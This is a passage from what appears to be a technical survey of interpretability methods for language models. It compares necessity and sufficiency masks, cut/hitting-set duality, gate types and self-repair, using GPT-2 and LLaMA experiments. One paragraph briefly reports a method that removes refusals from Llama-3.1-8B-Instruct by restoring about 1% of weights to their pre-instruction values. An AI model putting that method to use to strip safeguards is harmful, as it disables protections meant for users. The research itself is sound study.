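The third possibility is to train the mask to make the model give the answer to the corrupted prompt. Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, used this target to find the components of Meta's LLaMA-13B that fetch the value of a variable in simple arithmetic. The corrupted prompt gave the variable x a different value. The mask selected from 1,640 attention heads and MLP blocks, and the selected components' outputs at the last token were replaced with those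 from the corrupted prompt.

The mask trained only on this condition selected ten MLP blocks in the later layers, and the model gave the corrupted prompt's answer in 93% of test cases. But these blocks probably carried the finished result rather than the value of x. When the corrupted prompt changed only the operation, say from plus to minus, the model's answer should have stayed the same because x had not changed, yet it did so in only 11% of cases.

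Davies and colleagues then added this second condition to training. The new mask selected nine heads and one MLP block, mostly in the middle of the model. It scored 84% on the first test and 82% on the second. It also worked on multiplication, which was not used in training, with scores of 84% and 91%. Like $L_{\text{other}}$, the extra condition excluded a cut close to the output that affected too much.

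Requiring a specific wrong answer gives some protection against wrecking the model, since a wrecked model can't calculate the corrupted prompt's answer. However, a cut that erased the value of x without supplying another would destroy the behaviour and still fail this requirement. A mask trained this way may therefore contain more than the smallest cut.

### Cutting toxicity out of GPT-2

Li, Davies and Nadeau contrast a path through a circuit with a cut across it. A sufficient set of edges contains a complete path that carries the behaviour from input to output, while a cut removes at least one edge from every such path. If a behaviour depends on a single chain of twenty edges, a sufficiency mask has to keep all twenty, but a necessity mask can disable the behaviour by removing any one. A cut can therefore be much smaller than the circuit it disables, and its edges needn't connect to each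 other.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* reports that ablating the 20 top-ranked edges reduced faithfulness to below 0.1 in all four models tested, even though the circuits sufficient for the behaviour were often large. The paper ranked edges with a gradient-based method rather than a trained mask.

In their main experiment, Li, Davies and Nadeau tried to stop GPT-2 small from writing toxic text. They treated the model as a graph of 158 nodes (the input, the output, 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks) with 11,611 edges. The target data were posts from a 4chan forum that a Google classifier had scored above 0.9 for toxicity. The other data were 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. Every edge started fully on. The penalty for removing an edge rose during training, which favoured first finding a set of edges whose removal worked and then shrinking that set.

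The penalty printed for this experiment, $\sum_e w_e$, has the wrong sign. Since $w_e=1$ means that edge $e$ stays, adding this term to the loss would penalise keeping edges and push training towards removing nearly all of them. According to a footnote, the penalty should keep the set of ablated edges small, and the trained mask did remove very few, so the intended formula was presumably $\sum_e(1-w_e)$.

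The digit experiment uses the penalty $\sum_e\sqrt{1-w_e}$, which has the right sign. The square root also favours mask values close to 0 or 1, because half-ablating two edges adds 1.41 to the penalty, while fully ablating one adds 1.

The researchers trained one mask with zero as the replacement value, which ablated 12 edges, and another with the mean, which ablated 84. They compared both with three ways of changing the weights. Gradient ascent only raises the loss on toxic text, while joint fine-tuning also keeps the loss on ordinary text low. Task arithmetic fine-tunes a copy of the model on toxic text and subtracts the resulting weight changes from the original model's weights.

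In the table, toxicity is a classifier's score from 0 to 1 for the model's completions of toxic prompts. The worst prompts are those where the intact model scored above 0.9.

| Model | Loss on toxic text | Toxicity, all prompts | Toxicity, worst prompts | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text after toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact GPT-2 | 4.954 | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
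| 12 edges, zero | 5.027 | 0.328 | 0.567 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 edges, mean | 4.895 | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.180 | 4.515 |
| Gradient ascent | 21.339 | 0.015 | 0.013 | 15.287 | 18.415 |
| Joint fine-tuning | 11.817 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 4.240 | 7.402 |
| Task arithmetic | 5.357 | 0.351 | 0.631 | 4.427 | 4.731 |

Both masks reduced toxicity with almost no damage to ordinary text, but neither eliminated it. The objective was supposed to raise loss on toxic text, but that loss rose by only 0.07 with 12 edges removed and fell slightly with 84 removed. *Circuit Breaking* defines removing a behaviour as pushing its loss above a threshold, and by that definition the behaviour largely survived. The masked models write less toxic text but still predict toxic text about as well as before. The paper's text also claims that the 12-edge mask beat task arithmetic on every measure, but its table shows that task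 arithmetic raised the toxic loss more.

Gradient ascent ruined the model's predictions on ordinary text because it leaves out the protective term. Joint fine-tuning did much better on ordinary text alone, but its loss rose to 7.402 when toxic text came before the ordinary text. A test on ordinary text alone would have missed that damage, so specificity needs testing on inputs close to the target behaviour as well as on unrelated ones.

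Li, Davies and Nadeau argue that masks have an advantage over fine-tuning because they can change the model in fewer ways. Ordinary web text contains some toxic passages, so the two loss terms partly conflict. Fine-tuning millions of weights could satisfy both by memorising the toxic examples in the target data. A mask can only remove existing connections, so it is less able to memorise them.

### Knowledge-critical subnetworks

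Bayazit and colleagues looked for the individual weights that GPT-2 needs to express small groups of related facts. Weights are finer components than edges or neurons, and ablating one means setting it to zero. Each target group contained 11 to 40 facts from WordNet or ConceptNet, two databases of relations between concepts. For example, the model had to predict "building" after "A house is a".

The training objective combines two kinds of loss with a penalty on the number of removed weights. With $p$ for the intact model's prediction, $p_z$ for the prediction after removal and $U$ for the uniform distribution over the vocabulary, the losses are

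$$L_{\text{suppress}} = D_{\text{KL}}(U\,\|\,p_z), \qquad L_{\text{maintain}} = D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_z)$$

The suppression loss applies to the target facts. The maintenance loss applies separately to other facts in the same format and to Wikipedia text. It compares the masked model's predictions with the original model's rather than with the correct answers, so improving the model on other data does not reduce the loss.

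Bayazit and colleagues also avoided the gap between fractional and rounded masks. They rounded the mask on every forward pass, so the model ran with each weight either fully present or fully absent. They computed gradients as if the mask were still continuous, a trick called the straight-through estimator.

The masks applied only to the upper half of GPT-2's layers, because masks over all the layers did more damage to the model's knowledge of other facts. The table gives the average results for seven groups of WordNet facts in GPT-2 small. The random masks removed the same share of each module as the trained ones.

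| Mask | Share removed | Perplexity on target facts (162.4 intact) | On other facts (73.2 intact) | On Wikipedia text (37.7 intact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, weights | 1.4% | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Random, weights | 1.4% | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |
| Trained, neurons | 4.7% | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |
| Random, neurons | 4.7% | +23.8 | +8.3 | +8.3 |

The weight masks kept 98.6% of the weights they could have removed. They damaged the target facts far more than random masks did and damaged everything else less, so the result depends on which weights are removed, not just how many. Larger versions of GPT-2 gave similar results. The effect also held for 20 phrasings of the facts that the researchers had not used in training.

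Still, removing the facts did not bring the model to the uniform prediction that the suppression loss trains towards. The masked model's perplexity averaged about 750, while a uniform prediction would give 50,257. GPT-2 small also predicted these facts fairly poorly before the removal. The right word ranked about 45th on average in the intact model and about 366th afterwards.

Masks over whole neurons suppressed the target facts more strongly but were less specific. On WordNet, they harmed other facts more than random neuron masks of the same size did. Bayazit and colleagues suggest that single neurons take part in several functions, so a mask can't remove one function without affecting the others. Individual weights may separate those functions better.

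Removing terms from the objective showed why each was needed. On a subset of the fact groups, the full objective raised target perplexity by 378 and perplexity on other facts by 1.6. Without the term for other facts, the increases were 21,141 and 1,698, even though the mask removed only 0.2% of the weights instead of 1.4%. Without a test on other facts, this mask would look better, because it removed fewer weights and raised target perplexity more. But it had apparently broken the model's ability to complete this kind of sentence, while raising perplexity on Wikipedia text by only 0.2. When the Wikipedia term was removed instead, perplexity on that text rose by 25.9.

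Bayazit and colleagues also checked whether removing more weights would bring back the target facts, since removing one more part of the exclusive-or network described earlier can restore a broken behaviour. They removed further weights at random, half a percentage point at a time, and the facts did not return to any significant extent.

However, masks trained on the same facts from different random starts selected mostly different weights, sharing only 3–4% of their combined total. Removing the weights selected by three of these masks together raised perplexity on the target facts by 1,984, compared with an average of 379 for one mask, so each mask had left the model some ability to express the facts. The combined removal was also less specific, raising perplexity on other facts by 45.

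Another experiment trained a sufficiency mask on the same facts to find a small set of weights that could express them alone. Removing those weights from the full model considerably suppressed the target facts but also harmed other facts. Bayazit and colleagues warn that such weights may be able to compute the facts in isolation without being responsible for them in the full model.

Finally, they tested whether the model could relearn what it had lost. They fine-tuned masked models on a set of common-sense questions and measured accuracy on 363 questions that depended on the removed facts. When training changed only a new answer layer, accuracy was 14.4 points lower than for the unmasked model, compared with 3.2 points lower for a random mask. When training changed all the weights, the learned mask's gap shrank to 3.6 points.

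### Necessity masks since 2025

More recent work keeps the basic design but changes the components, the size penalty and the replacement values. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) applies Davies and colleagues' method to directions in the model's internal vectors instead of whole heads. The researchers recorded activations from 500 samples, used singular value decomposition to find their component directions, and trained a mask on 80 examples to select the relevant directions. Masking directions can isolate one piece of information in a vector that carries several.

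*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replaces the penalty on removals with a fixed budget. The model can report the position of something researchers injected into its processing, or answer "none". One mask selects exactly $k$ heads whose altered outputs make a position report less likely, and another selects $k$ heads that make it more likely. Both had larger effects than random sets of $k$ heads from the same layers. Matching the layers rules out the possibility that any heads at that depth would have done as well.

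A fixed budget makes masks easier to compare, but the experimenter must still choose how much weight to give to other data. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) used BalancedSubnet as a baseline on OLMo-2, a newer and larger open model. It tested five values of that weight, from 0.1 to 0.9, and a range of mask sizes. These settings determine the balance between destruction and specificity, so a single trained mask shows only one possible compromise.

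The replacement value can also come from another version of the model. Arora and colleagues otherwise use their method to find components that preserve a behaviour, but they also trained a mask to remove refusals from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained it with reinforcement learning, using a separate judge's scores of whether the model refused. Returning 1% of the weights, about 80 million, to their values before instruction training was enough to remove refusals while maintaining the model's capabilities.

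*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) does not use gradient-trained masks. It searches for the $k$ heads whose removal most harms one task, and counts heads as specific to that task only if removing them does little harm to other tasks.

*Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) uses the name "necessity mask" differently, for the smallest set of heads that preserves a task when all the others output their mean. That set is a sufficiency mask by the definitions used here.

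## Why do the two objectives select different components when pathways are redundant?

In a hypothetical network, three components matter for a behaviour. A reader R computes the answer from a signal that either a primary component P or a backup B can supply. The score is 4.0 with all three, 3.8 with only R and P, and 3.0 with only R and B. It is zero if R is missing or if P and B are both missing.

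Removing P alone lowers the score by 25% and removing B alone lowers it by 5%, but removing both lowers it to zero. B is a backup component, meaning it contributes little in the intact network and more once another component is removed. B adds 0.2 to the score when P is present and 3.0 when P is absent.

For simplicity, let the sufficiency loss be the share of the intact score that is lost, plus 0.1 for each component kept. Let the necessity loss be the share that remains, plus 0.1 for each component removed.

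| Components kept | Score | Sufficiency loss | Necessity loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, P and B | 4.0 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| R and P | 3.8 | **0.25** | 1.05 |
| R and B | 3.0 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| P and B | 0 | 1.20 | **0.10** |
| Any one alone | 0 | 1.10 | 0.20 |
| None | 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The best sufficiency mask keeps R and P. It leaves out B because adding B would recover 5% of the score but add a penalty of 10%. If the penalty falls below 0.05, the mask keeps all three, so B's absence depends on the penalty as well as on the network. If P and B were equally good, {R, P} and {R, B} would have the same loss, and which one the mask keeps could depend on the random starting values.

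The best necessity mask removes only R. But suppose other behaviours also depend on R, and the damage to them adds $c$ to the loss. Removing R now adds $0.1 + c$ to the loss, while removing P and B still adds 0.2 if nothing else depends on them. Once $c$ exceeds 0.1, the best mask removes P and B instead, and shares only P with the sufficiency mask.

B belongs in this cut only if P does too. Removing B alone raises the necessity loss from 1.00 to 1.05, so a search that tests single removals from the intact network would reject B. If B could replace P perfectly, removing P alone wouldn't lower the loss either, and a search that changed one component at a time would never find the pair.

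### When sufficient sets and cuts determine each other

Although the masks select different components, the full collection of sufficient sets determines the full collection of cuts. To show this, we fix one threshold $\tau$ and one replacement value for each component, so that the same function $F$ defines both sufficient sets and cuts. We also assume that adding components never lowers the score. A hitting set is a set that shares at least one member with every sufficient set.

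1. *Every cut is a hitting set.* As shown earlier, a sufficient set that avoided a cut $K$ would make $V \setminus K$ sufficient too, so $K$ would not be a cut.
2. *Every hitting set is a cut.* Suppose $K$ shares a member with every sufficient set. $V \setminus K$ has no member in common with $K$, so it can't be sufficient. Its score is therefore below $\tau$, which makes $K$ a cut.

The cuts are thus exactly the hitting sets, and the minimal cuts (cuts that no longer work if any member is removed) are exactly the minimal hitting sets. By the same reasoning, the minimal sufficient sets are the minimal sets that share a member with every cut. With a threshold of 2.0, the minimal sufficient sets in the example are {R, P} and {R, B}. The minimal sets that share a member with both are {R} and {P, B}, so these are the two minimal cuts.

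Step 2 fails when researchers use a high threshold for "preserved" and a low one for "destroyed". If preserved means at least 3.5 and destroyed means below 1.0, every sufficient set contains P, so P alone is a hitting set. But removing P leaves a score of 3.0, so P alone is not a cut. Step 1 still holds, because a score of at least 3.5 can't also be below 1.0.

Step 1 can also fail when the two masks use different replacement values. Suppose the behaviour needs only the average output of some component D. A sufficiency mask that replaces outputs with their mean can discard D, while a necessity mask that replaces them with zero can destroy the behaviour by removing D alone. The sufficient set and the cut then share no components.

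Step 1 also fails when components interfere with each other. If we add a component N to the first example that lowers the score by 1.5 whenever R is working, and keep the threshold at 2.0, the intact network scores 2.5. Without P it scores 1.5, so {P} is a cut and P is essential. But R and B without N score 3.0, so {R, B} is a sufficient set that doesn't include P. P is essential only because N is present, and a sufficiency mask can drop N.

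A simple check on two trained masks is whether they share any components. If they share none, then one of them has failed at its own task, the network contains interference, or the two masks used incompatible thresholds or replacement values.

### The same result for input features

In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020), Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues proved this duality for the input features of classifiers, building on Reiter's 1987 theory of fault diagnosis. Researchers later applied it to circuits. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can change the prediction if they vary while the others stay fixed. Each abductive explanation is a minimal hitting set of the contrastive ones, and vice versa.

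One example from Ignatiev and colleagues has the same structure as R, P and B. A decision tree predicts that a user will skip any long item, and will read a short one if it starts a new thread or its author is known. The tree therefore predicts that the user will read a short item by a known author in a new thread. Changing the length alone reverses this prediction, as does changing both the thread and the author. Length therefore corresponds to R, and the other two features correspond to P and B. Ignatiev and colleagues call {short, new thread} the only abductive explanation, but {short, known author} is another under the rules they give for the tree.

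Two consequences of the duality carry over to circuits under the conditions above. Ignatiev and colleagues note that the features that form a contrastive explanation on their own are exactly those that occur in every abductive explanation. Similarly, the essential components of a circuit are exactly those that every sufficient set contains. The survey *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) adds that a feature occurs in some minimal abductive explanation if and only if it occurs in some minimal contrastive one. So a component belongs to some minimal sufficient set if and only if it belongs to some minimal cut. In the example, R, P and B each belong to at least one set of both kinds, and the masks differ because each returns only one set.

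The theorem covers contrastive explanations that change the prediction to anything else but, as Ignatiev and colleagues point out, not those that change it to one chosen alternative. With the same restriction, a version for circuits would not cover the target that Davies and colleagues used, because they required the ablated model to give the corrupted prompt's answer.

An abductive explanation has to work for every possible value of the remaining features, so fixing one more feature only reduces the number of cases to check. Adding a component to a circuit can do harm, however, because an ablated component normally takes one particular replacement value, and restoring its real value may create a combination that nobody tested.

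Hadad and colleagues recover the guarantee by testing circuits against a range of replacement values. The circuit must match the full network on a continuous region of inputs, and must still match it when the ablated components take any values the network can produce on a region at least as large. The allowed values must also include every mixture of values from different inputs. Restoring a component then gives it a value the test already covers, so adding components can't make the circuit do worse.

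On four image-recognition datasets, circuits found with zero or the mean as the replacement value passed the test of varied replacement values in only 33% to 63% of cases. Circuits that Hadad and colleagues built to pass the test always did, but on CIFAR-10 each one took about 90 minutes to find, compared with a fraction of a second for an ordinary circuit. The networks were small, and current verification software can't handle large language models.

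### Finding small circuits by looking for cuts

The duality also gives a way to search for the smallest sufficient set. Hadad and colleagues remove each component from the full network in turn, then every pair, then every group of three, and record which removals break the network. After each round, they compute the smallest set that contains at least one component from each recorded removal. If that set is sufficient, it is the smallest sufficient set. If it isn't, the smallest sufficient set is at least that large.

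For R, P and B, the first round finds that R is a cut. The smallest hitting set is then R alone, which scores zero. The second round finds that {P, B} is also a cut, so the smallest hitting sets become {R, P} and {R, B}, both of which are sufficient at a threshold of 2.0. In the experiments, some circuits found by removing one component at a time were the same size as the lower bound, which proves that no smaller circuit is sufficient. Computing a smallest hitting set is hard in the worst case, but modern solvers can often do it.

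Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard such searches are for multi-layer perceptrons, networks made only of successive layers of neurons. They found many versions of the search for a sufficient circuit to be NP-hard. This means that if P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. The difficulty remains even when the network is shallow. For many of the questions they studied, finding an answer guaranteed to be close to the best one is also intractable.

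These are worst-case results, so finding the smallest set may be easier in a trained model. But they mean that gradient descent on a mask is not guaranteed, in general, to find it. If a sufficiency mask and a necessity mask disagree, the cause could be redundancy or a poor solution to either problem.

A more modest goal, finding a quasi-minimal circuit, is feasible. This is a sufficient set with at least one known member whose removal makes it insufficient. A simple search adds components one by one, in any order, until the set becomes sufficient. The last component added is the known necessary member. Binary search can find such a component without testing every step, taking about 8 tests for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. However, the other members may be superfluous. If the order is B, P, R, the search returns all three and identifies R as necessary, although removing either B or P alone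 would leave the set sufficient.

Adolfi and colleagues use some of these terms differently. They use "necessary circuit" for the neurons shared by all sufficient circuits for a behaviour. They place a set whose removal breaks the network, here called a cut, under "circuit ablation".

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe redundancy at the level of edges. They look at all the edges into one receiving component and distinguish three patterns:

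- In an AND gate, the receiver works only if every incoming edge is present.
- In an OR gate, the receiver works fully as long as one edge is present.
- In an ADDER gate, each edge contributes separately, so each removal reduces the receiver's effect.

They illustrate the gates with a one-layer transformer in which two heads each output 1. If $x$ is the sum of the heads' outputs, then $\max(0, x-1)$ is an AND gate and $1-\max(0, 1-x)$ is an OR gate. For the ADDER gate, the second head outputs 1.5 and the result is the sum, which can be 0, 1, 1.5 or 2.5.

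In their main theoretical result, Chen and colleagues identify the edges each objective requires. For the best faithfulness with the fewest edges, a circuit needs every AND edge, every ADDER edge and any one edge from each OR gate. They define completeness by how much the model's output changes when the circuit is removed, so it is a criterion of necessity. For the best completeness with the fewest edges, a circuit needs every OR edge, every ADDER edge and any one edge from each AND gate.

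When two edges feed an OR gate, either one is enough to make the gate work. A circuit that runs alone therefore needs only one of them, but researchers must remove both from the full model to disable the gate. An AND gate needs all its edges, so a circuit that runs alone must include every one, while removing any single edge from the full model disables the gate.

ADDER edges belong in both circuits only because the goal is the greatest possible effect. If the goal is instead to reach a threshold, an ADDER gate can behave like an AND gate or an OR gate. The two edges in the toy model contribute 1 and 1.5, so reaching a threshold of 2 requires both edges (AND), while either edge alone is enough to reach a threshold of 0.8 (OR).

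The result also assumes that each receiver connects directly to the output, and it can fail when gates are stacked. Chen and colleagues draw a six-edge circuit in which an AND gate and an OR gate, with two input edges each, feed into an ADDER gate. A sufficient circuit needs five edges, because it can drop one OR edge, and their most compact complete circuit also has five, because it drops one AND edge. But removing the two edges into the ADDER gate disables the whole circuit, so the smallest cut has two edges. The same happens with R, P and B. R is a single point of failure after an OR gate, so the smallest cut contains neither P nor B.

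The toy OR gate also shows why gradient methods can miss redundant edges. With both heads on, $x=2$, and the output doesn't change until $x$ falls below 1, so the slope for each switch is zero. Edge attribution patching relies on these slopes and misses both edges. ACDC removes one edge because the output doesn't depend on it while the other is present, then keeps the other because the output now does depend on it. Edge Pruning also keeps one edge, and the mask's initial values determine which one.

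With fractional masks, two half-open switches give $x=1$ and hence the full output, at the same penalty as one open switch and one closed. Rounding could then keep both edges or neither. Chen and colleagues report that trained masks tend to give lower values to edges that share a gate. A necessity mask that starts with every switch fully on has the opposite problem, because closing either switch slightly earns no reward. Random gates like those in Edge Pruning may help, since they sometimes close both switches in the same draw.

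### Why the denoising objective is a necessity objective

Most circuit discovery methods use the sufficiency objective from earlier, with replacement values from corrupted prompts and a limit on the number of edges in the circuit $C$. Chen and colleagues call this the noising objective.

Their denoising objective exchanges the clean prompt $x$ and the corrupted prompt $x'$:

$$\min_C\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,x')}\Big[D\big(p(\cdot\mid x')\,\|\,p_C(\cdot\mid x',x)\big)\Big]$$

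again with a limit on the number of edges in $C$. Now the edges in $C$ carry corrupted values, everything outside $C$ carries clean values, and the output should match the full model's output on the corrupted prompt. A small circuit does well only if corrupting it is enough to replace the original answer, even though the rest of the network still receives clean information. That makes the circuit a cut.

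The denoising objective stores the clean values and lets the circuit recompute its own, whereas an ordinary necessity mask stores the corrupted values and lets the rest of the model recompute its own. The denoising objective also has no separate term for protecting other behaviours.

The asymmetry that Heimersheim and Nanda described explains which edges this objective finds. When the run starts from the corrupted prompt, the loss has a nonzero gradient for both edges of the toy OR gate, which favors keeping both in the circuit. AND edges become harder to find.

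Chen and colleagues add the noising and denoising objectives together to find circuits that are both faithful and complete. They also classify edges by comparing the circuits that each objective finds separately. An edge found only by noising counts as AND, one found only by denoising as OR, and one found by both as ADDER.

This classification conflicts with part of the theory behind it. If P and B form an OR gate, the noising mask keeps only one of them, say P, while the denoising mask keeps both. P then appears in both circuits and counts as an ADDER edge, so only B counts as an OR edge. In an AND gate, the denoising mask keeps only one edge, which is also misclassified as ADDER. Edge attribution patching should avoid these errors because it finds no OR edges by noising and no AND edges by denoising, but ACDC and Edge Pruning should still produce them.

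The two circuits also need to be similar in size. If the noising circuit is much larger, it will contain ADDER edges that the denoising circuit was too small to include, and these will look like AND edges. Chen and colleagues estimated that the best size ratio is between 1.03 and 1.12 to 1, and used equal sizes.

### What happened in GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues used three tasks. Besides the Mary-and-John task, GPT-2 small had to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17, and to follow "Many girls insulted" with "themselves". They ran ACDC, edge attribution patching and Edge Pruning with each objective and compared circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges.

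The first experiment tested whether the classified edges behave like gates. It removed one or two edges into the same receiver on the Mary-and-John task, 30 times for each receiver. The table gives the remaining effect on the output, measured as KL divergence. For single removals, it shows the result for each of the two edges.

| Edge type | Both edges present | One edge removed | Both edges removed |
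|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 or 0.04 | 0.00 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 or 0.27 | 0.00 |
| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32 or 0.36 | 0.00 |

These numbers fit the definitions closely. Removing single edges is a weak test, because the method classified the edges by their response to similar changes. Removing OR edges together gives better evidence, because it confirms that two edges with almost no individual effect can have a large joint effect.

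Chen and colleagues compared the classified edges that ACDC found with the roles that Wang and colleagues had assigned to the components. AND gates usually combined components with different roles. For example, an induction head, which continues a pattern from earlier in the text, needed input both from heads that detect a repeated name and from heads that track the previous word. OR gates almost always combined components with the same role, such as several induction heads feeding one later head. One would expect this if OR gates connect backups.

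Next, the researchers removed whole circuits from the model. The table gives the results for 1,000-edge circuits on the Mary-and-John task. Lower accuracy and higher divergence mean that the removal did more damage.

| Method | Measure | Noising | Denoising | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Accuracy | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| | KL divergence | 0.81 | 0.96 | 1.03 |
| Edge attribution patching | Accuracy | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
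| | KL divergence | 0.74 | 0.96 | 1.02 |
| Edge Pruning | Accuracy | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| | KL divergence | 1.08 | 1.11 | 1.13 |

Removing circuits found with the combined objective did more damage than removing noising circuits of the same size, on this task and the other two. But denoising alone accounts for most of the improvement. Combining the objectives adds only a little more, and the differences in divergence are mostly within the reported spread of about 0.1. These results support the view that the necessity objective makes the circuits more complete.

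A circuit can still pass the removal test when it leaves out a backup. In the R, P and B example, the circuit {R, P} retains 95% of the score on its own, and removing it eliminates the behaviour, so it passes both tests without containing B. Any circuit that includes an essential component will pass the removal test, whatever else it leaves out.

Wang and colleagues used a stricter definition of completeness that does detect the missing backup. It requires the circuit and the full model to respond alike when the same components are removed from both. Without P, the circuit {R, P} scores zero and the full model scores 3.0. Chen and colleagues preferred the simpler test, which misses the backup, because the strict test's result depends on which components the researcher removes. With five sampled removals, ACDC's score on the strict test was 1.1 with a standard deviation of 1.6, compared with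 a standard deviation of 0.13 on the simple test.

If noising picks one OR edge arbitrarily, its circuits should vary more between runs. Chen and colleagues therefore extracted circuits with 30 random seeds and computed the Hamming distance between each pair, which is the number of edges that one circuit has and the other lacks. They report how much the average distance fell with the combined objective. For 1,000-edge circuits, the reductions were:

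| Method | Mary and John | Greater number | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 21.8 | 23.6 | 19.7 |
| Edge attribution patching | 4.7 | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| Edge Pruning | 89.6 | 97.5 | 108.2 |

The combined objective gave more consistent circuits in every case, and the effect was largest for Edge Pruning. However, Chen and colleagues report the differences between averages but not the averages themselves. Two circuits with 1,000 edges each can differ by up to 2,000 edges, so a reduction of 90 could leave them nearly identical or still mostly different. The comparison also doesn't include denoising alone.

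Chen and colleagues write in their main text that Edge Pruning optimised the combined objective, but in the appendix they write that the two goals interfered with each other during training. They therefore trained a noising mask and a denoising mask separately and averaged the masks' values. Averaging may itself make circuits more consistent, because edges that both masks favour will rank highly in most runs. The Edge Pruning results therefore can't show what training one mask on both objectives would do, which other joint methods address more directly.

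On all three tasks, the noising and combined circuits were about equally faithful, and the denoising circuits were less so. This agrees with the theory, since a denoising circuit may lack AND edges that it needs in order to run alone. With edge attribution patching, however, the combined circuits were clearly more faithful than the noising circuits, because noising found no OR edges and so missed even the one edge per OR gate that a sufficient circuit needs.

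ADDER gates contributed far more to the output than AND or OR gates, which suggests that the two objectives agree on many of the most influential edges. Some of that agreement may come from the classification error described above, which moves AND and OR edges into the ADDER class.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't identify other kinds of gate, such as exclusive-or. They argue that AND, OR and ADDER are adequate because together they cover every edge in the noising and denoising circuits. But any edge in these circuits must be in the noising circuit only, the denoising circuit only or both, so the three labels would cover every edge however the edges behaved. An exclusive-or pair would count as ADDER, because changing either edge alone always changes the result. Changing both edges would restore the original result, whereas changing both edges of a real ADDER gate would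 have the largest effect.

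## How do backup components in trained language models affect each mask?

Trained language models have two kinds of redundancy. In the first, several components do the same job at once, and the network would still give the right answer with fewer of them. In the second, a backup component contributes little until a primary component stops working.

Two measurements help distinguish components that work in parallel from dormant backups. A component's direct effect is how much its output adds to the right answer's logit. Its total effect is how much that logit changes when researchers ablate the component and let the rest of the network respond. A component that works in parallel with others can have a large direct effect and almost no total effect, while a dormant backup has little of either. When an ablation lowers the logit by less than the component's direct effect, the difference is self-repair.

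### How much of a lost effect returns

In GPT-2 small, three attention heads called name movers copy "Mary" to the output. When Wang and colleagues removed all three, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then ranked the remaining heads by direct effect and called the top eight backup name movers. Four of these had already behaved much like name movers before the removal, so the label may cover some heads that work in parallel with the name movers as well as dormant ones.

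Wang and colleagues suspected that backup components were caused by dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without it. They removed one layer at a time while the model completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. When they removed attention layers in the middle of the model, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

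Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads while models read ordinary text. They measured

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to the right token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, later components make up the rest, and self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$. "Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" found self-repair in several model families, but the fraction recovered varied. Later components might barely compensate for a head on one token and overcompensate on another, so that removing the head improved the prediction.

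The neurons that compensated also varied from token to token. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens tested. A necessity mask for a whole dataset may therefore have to remove many more components than a mask for one input.

### Compensation without a backup

Some self-repair comes from normalisation. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a scale that depends on the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by less and everything left in the stream counts for more. If the scale is $S$ before the removal and $S'$ after it, and no other component responds, then

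$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose the right token's logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other component has replaced the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as a rough guide.

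A mask can't switch off this rescaling, which can make a partial removal look less damaging than it was. Rescaling can't restore a behaviour that is completely gone, because multiplying a logit difference of zero still gives zero.

Compensation can also come from a component that counteracts the primary one. Suppose P adds 1.0 to the right answer's logit, and a later component N reads P's output and subtracts 0.7. When P is removed, N stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The formula above gives a self-repair of 0.7, although N has not replaced P. A necessity mask needs to remove only P. A sufficiency mask trained to maximise the logit difference will drop N, while training the mask to match the model's output favours keeping N.

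The 70% figure from McGrath and colleagues combines two kinds of compensation. Other attention layers take over, and MLP blocks that had been lowering the top answer's logit lower it less. By layer 23 of 32, nearly all the compensation came from the MLP blocks.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such opposition explains self-repair in general. They studied how four language models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the answer. The researchers moved these core neurons' activity gradually from its normal value towards its value on a statement with the opposite answer, and measured how much each later component supported the right answer. The contribution of a component $r$ was close to a straight line:

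$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

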